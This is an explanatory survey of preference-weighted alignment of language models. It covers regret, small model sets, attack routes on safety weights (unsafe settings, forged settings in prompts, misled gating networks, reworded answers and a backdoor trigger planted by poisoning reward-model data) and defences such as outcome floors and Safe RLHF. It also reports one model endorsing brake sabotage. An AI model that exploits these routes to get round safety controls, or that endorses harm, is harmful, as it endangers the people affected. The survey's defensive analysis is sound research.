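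The formula suggests that users' choices may matter less in long answers, because S adds up over every token while τ stays the same. Suppose two users start at 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8, and the shifting eventually brings both to the same weights. The total lead of helpfulness over brevity then differs between their answers by τ × log 16, or about 2.8 points, however long the answers are. MATO also states the original weights in the prompt, which should preserve some of their influence. A weight of exactly 0 never changes, so the shifting can't bring back harmlessness if a user gives it no weight.

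### What do the wrong weights cost?

Users can also be badly served when the weights they state, or the ones a system infers for them, are wrong. The usual measure of the damage is regret, which is the score of the best available answer minus the score of the answer chosen using the wrong weights, with both scores calculated using the true weights.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) simulates people choosing who should receive a scarce resource, such as a kidney. Each decision has five candidates described by five features, and each simulated person has known weights on the features. A program infers the weights from the person's choices between pairs of candidates. The simulated people are sometimes torn or indifferent but still have to choose, which they do in one of three ways.

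| How undecided people chose | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The figures are percentages of the range between the best and worst options. Wrong weights that barely worsen the result of a typical decision can therefore make the result of a particular one much worse.

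To find the worst case exactly, Flanigan and Si look for the most damaging difference between two options. Let u be the true weights, v the wrong ones, and d the best option's scores minus the chosen option's. If scores run from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret is the largest value of

Σ uᵢdᵢ, subject to Σ vᵢdᵢ ≤ 0 and every dᵢ between −1 and 1.

The first condition is that the wrong weights rate the chosen option at least as highly as the best one. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity, but the user states 0.6 and 0.4. In the worst case, one answer scores 2/3 on helpfulness and 0 on brevity, and the other scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on brevity. Both answers score 0.4 under the stated weights, so the system may pick the second, but they score 0.53 and 0.20 under the true weights. Picking the second therefore loses the user a third of a point, out of a maximum possible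 loss of 1.

Flanigan and Si also prove a simpler limit. If the absolute errors in the weights add up to ε, regret is at most 2ε, because the wrong weights can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. In this example ε is 0.4, so the limit is 0.8, well above the true worst case.

The calculation is even neater for preference directions. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, prove that if the reward differences between options can be any arrow of length up to 1, the worst-case regret is the sine of the angle θ between the true and stated directions. The reasoning is short:

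1. Split the true direction into a part along the stated direction, of length cos θ, and a part at right angles to it, of length sin θ.
2. The difference d between the best and chosen options can't point forwards along the stated direction, or the system would have picked the best option. The first part therefore adds nothing to the regret.
3. Since d has length at most 1, the second part adds at most sin θ. Regret reaches this value when d lies exactly along the second part.

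This holds for angles up to 90 degrees, and beyond that the regret can reach its maximum of 1. The regret is about 0.17 at 10 degrees and 0.5 at 30 degrees. Ten degrees is a small error, roughly the difference between equal weights and weights of 0.59 and 0.41.

Regret is usually far lower when the front is smooth. If the possible outcomes fill a ball of diameter 1, for example, turning the preference direction by a small angle θ moves the best outcome only slightly. The regret is then (1 − cos θ)/2, which is less than 0.01 at 10 degrees. For the hardest set of options, the regret is sin θ, because a small error in the direction can switch the choice to a very different answer.

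A user who is happy with the answers to one kind of question may still have the wrong weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that low regret on one set of options doesn't show that learned preference weights are accurate, and generally doesn't carry over to another set.

Besbes and colleagues also show that when the true direction is known only to lie within some range, using the central axis of the narrowest cone that contains the range keeps worst-case regret low. For two objectives known only to have non-negative weights, that axis represents equal weights. It is 45 degrees from either extreme, so the worst-case regret is still 0.71. With three objectives, the regret rises to 0.82. Equal weights are therefore the safest default by this measure, but asking users for their weights is much better.

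### How few models can cover every choice?

If the same model is nearly the best for many choices of weights, a provider may need only a few models to keep everyone's regret low. To find them, Kim and colleagues propose PALM, which lays out a grid of weights, obtains models for only some of the grid points, and then discards any model the others make redundant.

The search saves work by using the fact that the best achievable weighted sum is a convex function of the weights. Halfway between two choices of weights, this sum can't exceed the average of the best values at those two. In the inflation example, suppose the provider already has the single line and the full page. The single line is best at a helpfulness weight of 0.2, where it scores 7.8, and the full page is best at 0.8, where it scores 7.6. The best score at 0.5 can then be at most 7.7. The existing answers score only 6.0 and 5.5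 there, so it is worth looking for another, and the search finds the paragraph, which scores 6.5.

At a weight of 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, no answer can score more than 7.05, and the paragraph already scores 6.65. A provider willing to accept a loss of 0.4 can skip that weight without training anything.

Kim and colleagues prove that the number of models is at most

k × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/a))^(k−1),

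where k is the number of objectives, and μ and a set how much loss the provider accepts, with smaller values meaning less loss. This limit grows very quickly with the number of objectives, but in tests far fewer models were enough to get close to the best scores. The table shows the largest set they reported for each task. Some of these "models" are settings for combining specialists' predictions, which need no further training.

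| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

PALM's sets of models generally lost less than equally large sets with evenly spaced or random weights at the worst-served weights tested. The comparison favours PALM somewhat, because it obtains more models than it keeps and the alternatives don't. For HelpSteer, Kim and colleagues chose four rewards with little overlap from ArmoRM's 19. The loss grew only moderately when they tested the same five models on weights spread across all 19.

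Evenly spaced weights can also make some models in a small set redundant. Kim and colleagues asked sets of three models from the safety task whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. In the evenly spaced set, the model with equal weights gave nearly the same answer as the one with all its weight on safety. PALM's third model instead had weights of about 0.70 on answer quality and 0.30 on safety, and it gave a clearly different answer.

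A small set of models is easier to inspect for harmful behaviour than an unlimited range of settings. But both sets in the rabbit example include a model with no weight on safety, because they have to cover every choice of weights, including that one.

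## Can a hostile user or prompt turn the weights against safety?

If a provider lets users choose a model with no weight on safety, people who want harmful answers can choose it too. If the provider blocks such settings, a hostile user might still write text that competes with the weights, manipulate a network that chooses the weights, or manipulate the reward model so that sensible weights are applied to wrong scores.

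### Choosing unsafe weights openly

This route requires only that the interface accept the weights, so it is available in every design with user-chosen weights unless the provider restricts their range.

A weight of zero on harmlessness doesn't reward harm, but it can be nearly as bad as a weight that does. Suppose that, when asked about dangerous combinations of medicines, the reference model refuses 999 times in 1,000 and gives the full answer, including doses, once. This leaves out the careful answer to simplify the arithmetic. By the formula from the introduction, training multiplies the odds of the full answer by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the full answer's weighted sum minus the refusal's.

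| Helpfulness / harmlessness | Gap | Full answer, β = 0.2 | Full answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.6 | 2% | 29% |
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 13% | 96% |
| 0.8 / −0.6 (a direction) | 1.4 | 52% | 99.9% |

At zero weight, only the KL penalty keeps the model from giving the full answer. Halving the penalty raises the share of replies that give the full answer from 13% to 96%, so a provider can't tell from the weights alone whether a setting is safe.

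The last row needs a design that accepts negative weights, as Shi and colleagues' formula for combining specialists does. Other designs formally exclude them. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reward model that takes the user's weights as input and steers a larger, frozen language model. The weights enter through a linear layer that would also process negative numbers, so the software around the model has to reject them.

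The evidence from real models consists largely of examples. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes answers from models trained with different weights. The method, RACO, trains a separate model for each choice of weights, so users can change the weights only if the provider lets them switch models. When asked for an explicit sex scene between two adults, the model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one sentence, while the model with a weight of 0.5 refused but offered to write a romantic scene instead. When another user described accidentally kicking a classmate and pretending it hadn't happened, both models advised an apology and differed mainly in tone.

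In these examples, the model still refused at the lower weight, but it refused in a different way. Both prompts are weak tests, because fiction about consenting adults is much less harmful than instructions for hurting someone.

Chen and colleagues also compare training methods with harmlessness weighted at 0.2. In one example, a user said he planned to damage the bicycle brakes of someone he found annoying. The RACO model told him not to, while a model trained with a rival method, AMoPO, called it a great plan. The researchers picked these examples to show RACO's advantage, so the examples don't show how often either model behaves this way. But the same weight can produce different levels of safety under different training methods.

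RACO's advantage may also disappear at the settings a hostile user would want. When objectives conflict during training, RACO adds a correction that can protect the one with less weight. But it caps each objective's share of the correction at that objective's weight, so harmlessness gets no share at zero weight. The published tests cover weights from 0.2 to 0.8, so they don't show what happens at zero. Chen and colleagues released only the trained models they had found safe, to avoid misuse.

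### What happens to an objective with no weight?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a general reason to worry about anything a goal leaves out. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose goal mentions only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so raising any one of them uses some up. The argument then takes four steps:

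1. Suppose the machine has reached a state in which an omitted attribute is above its lowest possible level.
2. Lowering that attribute a little frees some resources.
3. The machine can spend those resources on an attribute that its goal does mention, which raises its score.
4. The original state was therefore not the best one for the machine's goal. In the best state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level.

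Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when continued optimisation leaves the person arbitrarily badly off overall, even though the attributes included in the goal improve.

An objective is an omitted attribute in this sense if it has zero weight or never appears on the list. For example, an app with sliders only for helpfulness and brevity omits harmlessness for every user.

But two of the argument's assumptions fit language models poorly. The first is that every attribute competes with the others, but explaining inflation clearly doesn't make an answer less harmless. The second is that the machine optimises without limit, whereas a KL penalty limits how far a language model is optimised. The covariance formula implies that a small increase in the weight on helpfulness lowers harmlessness only on prompts where more helpful answers tend to be more harmful.

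A provider could find that removing the weight on harmlessness barely changes the model's average harmlessness score across ordinary conversations, because most of them give the model no chance to do harm. But a hostile user will choose prompts where safety and completeness conflict, and the weight probably matters more there. For example, leaving doses out of an answer about poisons makes it safer but less complete.

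### Text that competes with the setting

When the weights are part of the prompt, hostile text can interfere with them in two ways. A long or insistent request can outweigh them if it influences the model more than a couple of numbers at the start. The model can also mistake hostile text for the weight setting if it resembles the text that normally contains the weights. Both attacks depend on the model being unable to reliably tell who wrote which words.

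Directional Preference Alignment, SteerLM, Rewards-in-Context and MAESTRO are exposed to forged settings because they put weights or target scores in the prompt. One version of *Preference Orchestrator* is also exposed, because it computes the weights with a separate network and then adds them to the prompt as text. Designs that mix adapters or combine predictions are exposed only to harmful requests.

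The usual training doesn't prepare a model for a forged setting, because each training prompt contains only one setting. If a prompt contains two that conflict, the model might follow the first, the last or some mixture. Training doesn't determine which, and the model's behaviour could differ between short and long prompts.

The damage also depends on how strongly the model responds to its setting. In Karouzos and Aletras's comparison, weights in the prompt had little effect, so forged weights would probably have had little effect too. Making a model more responsive to honest users' settings also makes it more responsive to forged ones. Designs based on target scores carry an extra risk, because an attacker who forges a target can request harm directly.

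There appears to be no published test of forged or competing settings in a model with user-chosen weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer prompts dilute the weights, which makes interference from competing settings plausible. But their suggestion concerns ordinary text and isn't evidence about deliberate attacks.

### Networks that choose the weights

Some systems infer the weights from the prompt instead of letting users choose them. This could improve safety, since a dangerous question can get a high weight on harmlessness even if the user wouldn't have chosen one. But a hostile user can try to word a dangerous question so that the system treats it as harmless.

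ArmoRM, the 19-objective reward model, has a network of this kind, called a gate. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to get a large weight on prompts that could easily trigger unsafe answers and a small one on maths problems. The gate takes the reward model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt and passes it through three hidden layers. A final step makes the 19 weights positive and scales them to sum to 1.

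The researchers trained the gate on ten datasets of human and AI preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula, while keeping the rest of the reward model fixed. Nothing in this training directly requires a high safety weight on dangerous prompts. The gate learns a high weight only where it helps predict the preferred answer. The gate's final step rules out a safety weight of exactly zero, but the weight can still be negligible.

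ArmoRM with its gate chose the better answer 92.2% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. An ordinary reward model built on the same language model did so 87.8% of the time. The improvement combines the effects of the gate and the 19 objectives, so it can't be credited to the gate alone. Wang and colleagues report no test with prompts written to mislead the gate.

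*Preference Orchestrator* trains its network differently. For each prompt in a preference dataset, it takes the answer people preferred and scores it on every objective. It then turns the scores into target weights:

wₖ = e^(rₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/τ),

where τ sets how strongly the highest score dominates. The network learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone. Suppose τ is 1 and people preferred a refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. The target is then about 0.05 on helpfulness and 0.95 on harmlessness, which is sensible for a dangerous question.

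However, the target depends on the arbitrary zero points of the rewards. If the developer adds 3 to every helpfulness score, the answers keep the same helpfulness ranking, but the target for the same refusal becomes 0.5 and 0.5. The safety weight can therefore be far too low even without an attacker. The paper's tasks include summarisation, question answering and mathematical reasoning, where such a mistake would be hard to notice.

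HoE, the system described in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025), is partly exposed to hostile prompts even though users set its weights outside the prompt. It keeps several adapters, each suited to a particular choice of weights. The user's weights select the nearest adapters, but small networks called routers then decide how strongly each one acts, based on the model's internal representation of the text. Two prompts with identical weights can therefore get different mixtures of adapters, and a hostile prompt could in principle shift the mixture towards helpfulness.

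A misled network can do as much damage as a user who openly picks unsafe weights.

### Correct weights on wrong scores

Well-chosen weights can still fail if the scores are wrong. Suppose a refusal scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and a full answer to a harmful request scores 1 and 0. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, the refusal wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If the harmlessness scorer mistakenly gives the full answer 0.6 instead of 0, the full answer's total rises to 0.72 and it wins. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the refusal would still win despite that mistake. But if the scorer rates the full answer as more harmless than the refusal, the full answer wins under every choice of weights, even with all the weight on harmlessness.

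Systems that consult a reward model while answering, such as *Swiss-Knife* and Lin and colleagues' method, are the most exposed because a hostile prompt reaches the reward model directly. If a system uses its reward model only during training, wrong scores can still have shaped its behaviour, but a user can exploit only what it has already learned.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines how small changes of wording can reverse a reward model's choice between two answers without changing which one is really better. It covers four reward models and three kinds of change:

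- **Rewording** replaces some words in the answers with others of similar meaning. The researchers used the reward model's internal calculations to find the words that mattered most.
- **Added phrases** attach a reassuring remark to the worse answer and a warning to the better one.
- **A planted trigger** is a word in the prompt that reverses the choice. It works only if someone has tampered with the reward model's training data, and the tests used a model trained on data that was 10% poisoned.

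The study then looks for signs of these changes inside the reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On dialogues from Anthropic-HH, a classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with 92–95% accuracy. A classifier using the raw activity reached 51–56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

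The study also tests two repairs that don't retrain the reward model. Steering suppresses the features that the changes activate most. Correction uses all the features to learn an adjustment to the score. The table gives the range across reward models on Anthropic-HH.

| Change | Choices put right by steering | Choices put right by correction | Unchanged pairs still right, steering | Unchanged pairs still right, correction |
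|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 26–44% | 21–65% | 77–92% | 85–98% |
| Added phrases | 25–61% | 81–100% | 75–91% | 87–96% |
| Planted trigger (one model) | 95% | 21% | 96% | 98% |

Correction works well against added phrases, and steering works well against the trigger. Neither is reliable against rewording, which is worrying because reworded answers look the most natural. Both repairs also make the reward model misjudge some unchanged pairs. One of the four reward models, Beaver-7B, was trained specifically for safety but was vulnerable in much the same way as the others.

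These percentages don't measure how often such changes succeed, because the study kept only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the change and wrongly after it. Each model therefore started at 0% accuracy on the changed pairs. The rewording and the added phrases are also edits to the answers, which a chatbot user doesn't write. Only the trigger works through the prompt, and it requires tampering long before the conversation.

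The study tested all four reward models as single scores, so it doesn't show what would happen to a reward vector. Separate scorers for each objective might not all fail together, but ArmoRM computes its 19 scores from one shared representation, so a single misleading feature could distort several at once.

### Tests that vary both the setting and the prompt

To find out whether weights protect against hostile prompts, researchers would have to test a model on the same hostile prompts under many choices of weights. They would also have to check that it still answers harmless questions, because a model could resist every attack by refusing everything.

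Li and colleagues test HoE on both harmful prompts and harmless questions that look dangerous. The safety score is the share of harmful prompts on which the model avoids giving a harmful answer, and the helpfulness score is the share of harmless questions to which it responds correctly. HoE did better than Rewarded Soups and several other methods for combining models. LoRAMoE, which also routes between adapters, did well on summaries and maths but struggled on these two measures. Li and colleagues attribute this to its router, which was trained for equal weights on all four tasks and failed to distinguish hostile prompts from milder ones.

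Measuring both scores is the right approach, but the HoE test used only a router specialised for equal weights on helpfulness and safety. The results therefore don't show whether a user could weaken HoE's resistance by asking for 90% helpfulness.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) is more adjustable, with separate coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness. It measures harmlessness on 900 prompts, 300 from each of three collections of harmful questions and toxic chats. Its main comparison keeps both coefficients at 1. Most of the 900 prompts also appear to be plain harmful requests, not attempts to defeat a control.

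Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this directly in *Controllable Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to follow scores requested in the prompt, from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. They gave it 200 hostile prompts at three levels of difficulty from HackaPrompt, a collection from a prompt-hacking competition, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 for harmlessness. The helpfulness grades come from a separate set of ordinary questions, MT-Bench.

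| Setting | Helpfulness, ordinary prompts | Harmlessness, easiest attacks | Harmlessness, hardest attacks | Harmlessness, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum helpfulness | 7.11 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.37 |
| Maximum honesty | 6.22 | 6.09 | 4.11 | 5.27 |
| Maximum harmlessness | 4.09 | 8.40 | 5.50 | 7.30 |
| No setting (ordinary DPO) | 5.99 | 5.07 | 4.73 | 5.14 |

The setting affected safety more than the difficulty of the attack did. Switching from maximum harmlessness to maximum helpfulness lowered the score by 3.93 points on average, while going from the easiest to the hardest attacks lowered it by 2 to 3 points within either setting. At maximum helpfulness, the model was also less safe than the one trained by ordinary DPO on the same data. Adding the control therefore gave hostile users a more dangerous model, even though it gave cautious users a safer one.

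This happened even though the training was designed to prevent it. When a user requests a score for one objective, Guo and colleagues' method is supposed to keep the others as high as possible, so a request for maximum helpfulness should have left harmlessness as high as that request allowed. The training data also included 3,000 harmful instructions paired with hostile prompts. The model may have learned to associate the helpfulness setting with answering whatever the user asks.

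The test is good evidence that openly choosing an unsafe setting makes hostile prompts more effective. It doesn't show whether a hostile prompt can override a safe setting, because the prompts came from an existing collection and nobody wrote them to change or imitate this model's setting. The test also used only one small model, which by late 2026 is well behind the best. Users request scores rather than weights, and each setting in the table names a single objective, so the results don't cover a mixture such as 0.7 and 0.3.

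There seems to be no published study that tests numerical preference weights across a range of settings against prompts written to defeat them. Ordinary jailbreak tests show that safety training can fail, which is a reason to expect trouble here too, but the models tested have no preference weights for an attacker to change.

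## Which limits keep safety from depending on the weights?

Nobody has shown that numerical weights hold up against hostile prompts, so a provider may prefer to limit what the weights can do. A weight floor sets a minimum weight for harmlessness, but it doesn't set a level of safety. An outcome floor does, because it sets the minimum harmlessness score an answer must reach.

Suppose a model can give three answers to one prompt and two to another, and each answer is scored out of 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The provider sets a minimum harmlessness weight of 0.35, and the user picks that minimum.

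| Prompt | Answer (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Weighted sum | Passes an outcome floor of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (9, 2) | 6.55 | No |
| First | (7, 6) | **6.65** | Yes |
| First | (4, 9) | 5.75 | Yes |
| Second | (9, 2) | **6.55** | No |
| Second | (3, 6) | 4.05 | Yes |

With the same weights, the model picks an answer with a harmlessness score of 6 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. A weight floor above 0.6 would prevent the low score on the second prompt, but the model would then give (4 helpfulness, 9 harmlessness) on the first, losing three points of helpfulness although (7, 6) was safe enough. An outcome floor of 5 for harmlessness removes (9, 2) from both prompts, and the model uses the weights to choose among the remaining answers. Even a user who gives harmlessness no weight then gets (7, 6) on the first prompt and (3, 6) on the second.

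A weight floor limits the rate at which the model trades harmlessness for helpfulness. With a floor of 0.35, a point of harmlessness is worth at least 0.54 points of helpfulness, so the model gives up four points of harmlessness only if it gains at least 2.2 points of helpfulness. On the second prompt it gains six, so the floor doesn't prevent the trade. No weight below 1 guarantees a harmlessness score of 5. An answer that scores 10 on helpfulness and 4.9 on harmlessness beats one that scores 0 and 5 until the weight on harmlessness passes 99%.

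A provider whose model takes preference directions can restrict which ones it accepts. A floor of 0.35 on the harmlessness weight corresponds to directions at least 28 degrees from the helpfulness axis, towards harmlessness. This rules out negative entries for harmlessness, but it limits only the rate at which the model trades harmlessness for helpfulness. There seems to be no published test of how much safety such a restriction adds. MATO's penalty for straying from the user's weights can't replace the restriction, because it holds the model to unsafe weights as well as safe ones.

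### Rules that don't let one score make up for another

Decision analysts call the weighted sum a compensatory rule, because a strength on one criterion can compensate for a weakness on another. Non-compensatory rules prevent this in different ways:

- **A minimum level** rejects any option that falls short on one criterion, however good it is otherwise. An outcome floor is a rule of this kind.
- **A veto** stops one option from ranking above another if it is much worse on a single criterion. With a veto at three points of harmlessness, (9, 2) can't rank above (7, 6) or (3, 6).
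- **A lexicographic order** ranks options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. With harmlessness first, (4, 9) wins on the first prompt and (3, 6) on the second.

A veto of this kind only compares the available answers with each other. If the only answers are (9, 2) and (8, 1), it allows (9, 2) because no available answer is much safer. An outcome floor rejects both, so the model has to refuse.

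A strict lexicographic order is too sensitive for language models, because a difference of a hundredth of a point in harmlessness would outweigh any difference in helpfulness, and scorers make much larger errors than that. Scoring harmlessness as pass or fail solves this problem. Applying the user's weights to the answers that pass then gives an outcome floor again.

An outcome floor can also let an answer win that would lose under any weights without the floor. In the medicines example, the careful answer scored 0.45 on both objectives and never had the highest weighted sum. A harmlessness floor of 0.4 rules out the full answer, and the careful answer then beats the refusal whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.55.

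A minimum safety score for the finished answer works the same way whether the weights come from an honest user, a forged setting or a misled network. Of the four attack routes in the previous section, it therefore leaves open only the one in which the scores themselves are wrong.

### Letting training find the weight

*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced an influential way to train a model under an outcome limit. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Training maximises

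(average R) − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model), subject to average C ≤ d,

where R is the reward, C is the cost and d is the limit. To handle the limit, the method moves it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the model then maximises the average of

R − λ(C − d),

as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets it out. Training alternates between two updates:

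1. Keep λ fixed and adjust the model to raise this average.
2. Estimate the average cost of the model's recent answers, then raise λ if it is above the limit and lower it if it is below.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which used Safe RLHF on the dataset of the same name, states that the multiplier λ "controls the weighting of cost". Safe RLHF also divides the training signal by 1 + λ, which gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 3, cost has 75% of the weight. The method therefore still uses a weighted sum, but training finds the weight needed for the outcome the developer has set.

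A cost multiplier that works for one user's weights may not work for another's. Suppose a harmful full answer scores 1 for both helpfulness and cost, a refusal scores 0 for both, and the two are equal on every other quality. The reference model gives the two answers equally often, β is 0.1, and the provider wants the full answer at most 10% of the time. For a user with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, a multiplier of 0.42 is enough. With the same multiplier, a user who sets the weight to 0.8 gets the full answer 98% of the time. Keeping that user to 10% would take a multiplier of 1.02. A model with user-chosen weights therefore needs a multiplier that changes with the weights, or one large enough for the riskiest setting.

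### An average can hide harmful answers

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and counts an answer as safe if its cost is zero or less. If a model's answers to two prompts cost −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. A hostile user can send only the second prompt and get an answer with a cost of 5 every time.

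In the medicines example, a model that must average at least 0.4 for harmlessness can still give the full answer 60% of the time if it refuses the rest of the time. To rule this out, the limit must apply to each answer rather than to the average.

Peng and colleagues replace the cost with max(C, 0), so an answer earns no credit for being safer than necessary. In the two-prompt example, the average cost becomes 2.5. It can reach zero only if the model never gives an unsafe answer. Their method, RePO, trains on safe answers for helpfulness alone and penalises only the unsafe ones. The multiplier on the penalty can grow up to a cap but never shrinks.

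| Starting model | Training | Answers within the cost limit | Change in helpfulness | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | – | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | – | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | −1.20 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | +0.16 | 68.6% |

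Both Safe RLHF models easily met the average limit, with average costs of −12.50 and −6.92, yet 9% and 23% of their answers individually exceeded the limit. RePO, which was meant to make every answer safe, only reduced these shares to 4% and 9%, though it did so without losing helpfulness. The same cost model guided the training and counted the violations. GPT-4, which graded a different mix of prompts, judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

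Two other papers strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's, so that the new model should be no more likely to exceed any given level of cost. This controls rare but very harmful answers, but if the reference model gives out poison doses once in a hundred replies, the new model may do so too.

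Some methods leave the trained model unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calibrates the trade-off between reward and cost and applies it as the model generates text. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for safety with probability 1 without using a multiplier.

### Checking candidates before choosing one

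Systems that generate several candidates can check each one against a safety threshold before applying the weights. Karmakar and colleagues suggest this check for *Swiss-Knife* but did not test it. They had found that the system's random selection sometimes let through mildly harmful text when it should have deflected the question.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) makes a more general case for thresholds. It borrows satisficing from the study of human decisions, where people often pursue one main goal and only require the others to be good enough. On a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0, it found that about 90% of answers scoring above −12 were harmless. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) applies a threshold while a model is still reasoning. It argues that maximising safety can make answers too cautious and spoil the reasoning.

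A provider also has to decide what happens when no candidate passes. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a cap on how risky an answer may be, where risk comes from disagreement among the people rating it. They measure it as the average rating minus a cautious value,

−(1/a) × log(average of e^(−a × rating)),

where a larger a gives low ratings more influence. If a is 1 and everyone rates an answer 7, the risk is 0. If half the raters give 10 and half give 4, the average is still 7, but the risk is 2.3. A cap of 1 therefore rejects the second answer.

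If every candidate exceeds the cap, DARC goes back to the full set. This is sensible for disagreement about style, since the user still needs an answer. For safety, the same rule would remove the floor when every candidate is harmful. A safety floor therefore needs a refusal or another safe reply to fall back on.

### A safety step without a check

*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as lexicographic, meaning that it first removes harmful continuations and then lets the user's weights shape what remains. Users can weight empathy, sensitivity, a non-judgemental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness, but not harmlessness, so they can't trade it away directly.

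The safety step fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and records how its parameters change. It keeps the largest changes as a "harm vector" and subtracts a multiple of that vector from the original model. A small reward model that takes the user's preference weights as input then guides the choice of each token.

The subtraction makes harmful answers less likely, but it is not an outcome floor because nothing checks the finished answer. With Llama-3-8B, the method almost eliminated harmful answers, but the rate was already low with the weights simply placed in the prompt, so the Mistral-7B results are more informative. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, 50% of attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded with the weights in the prompt, 39% after subtracting the harm vector and 31% with the full method. On HarmEval, a similar set, the full method cut the rate from 28% to 6%.

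These are useful reductions, but a rule that put safety first would not let 31% through. The tests also used only one set of weights for each category of harm, so they don't show whether a user could raise the rate by choosing other weights.

### Letting only authorised users change the safety rules

Some users have good reasons to want different safety rules. For example, game developers write violent scenes, and people who train staff to recognise harassment need examples of it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, propose to serve them with one adjustable model that ordinary users never reach directly:

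1. An authorised user, such as a safety expert at a games company, writes a description of what the model may and may not produce.
2. The model's provider reviews the description and changes it where necessary.
3. The provider puts the approved version in the system prompt and gives the company access to the model with those rules already in place.

The rules are written in ordinary English, which allows distinctions that weights can't express. The example rules for a games company allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

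Zhang and colleagues combined eight types of risk into 256 sets of permissions and wrote each set in ten ways. They generated several answers to each prompt and penalized each answer 0.1 for every type of permitted risk it contained, 1 for failing to address the question and 3 for every type of forbidden risk. An answer with no forbidden content can receive a total penalty of at most 1.8, which is less than the penalty for one forbidden type, so helpfulness can never make up for forbidden content. The rule is therefore non-compensatory, even though it adds up penalties. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with lower penalties and no forbidden content.

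One test ran Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 prompts under eight sets of rules, with GPT-4o as the judge. Under the rules used in training, 52.0% of the trained model's answers were helpful and obeyed the rules, compared with 28.6% for the original model with the rules and five examples in its prompt. The share of answers that were helpful but broke the rules also rose, from 1.8% to 5.2%. Under new rules, helpful answers that obeyed the rules rose from 20.2% to 42.8%, and helpful answers that broke them rose from 3.0% to 8.0%.

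In a second test, one person graded answers to 200 prompts covering five realistic cases. The trained model gave helpful answers within the rules 77% of the time and helpful answers that broke them 8% of the time. For another version of Llama, with the rules and examples in its prompt, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%.

The review handles open requests for unsafe settings, but the approved rules are still text in the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a user's message might override them. They call their models robust because the models did as well as before on standard safety tests, but those tests used a generic system prompt with no custom rules to attack. They expect that training models to prioritize some instructions over others would help.

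### A floor is only as good as its scorer

Zhang and colleagues also tested an outcome floor, in which a second step checks each answer and substitutes a refusal for any it classifies as unsafe. The table shows the results for the rules used in training.

| Model | Who checks the answers | Helpful, within the rules | Helpful, breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to follow the rules | Nobody | 52.0% | 5.2% |
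| Trained to follow the rules | The same model | 45.5% | 3.0% |
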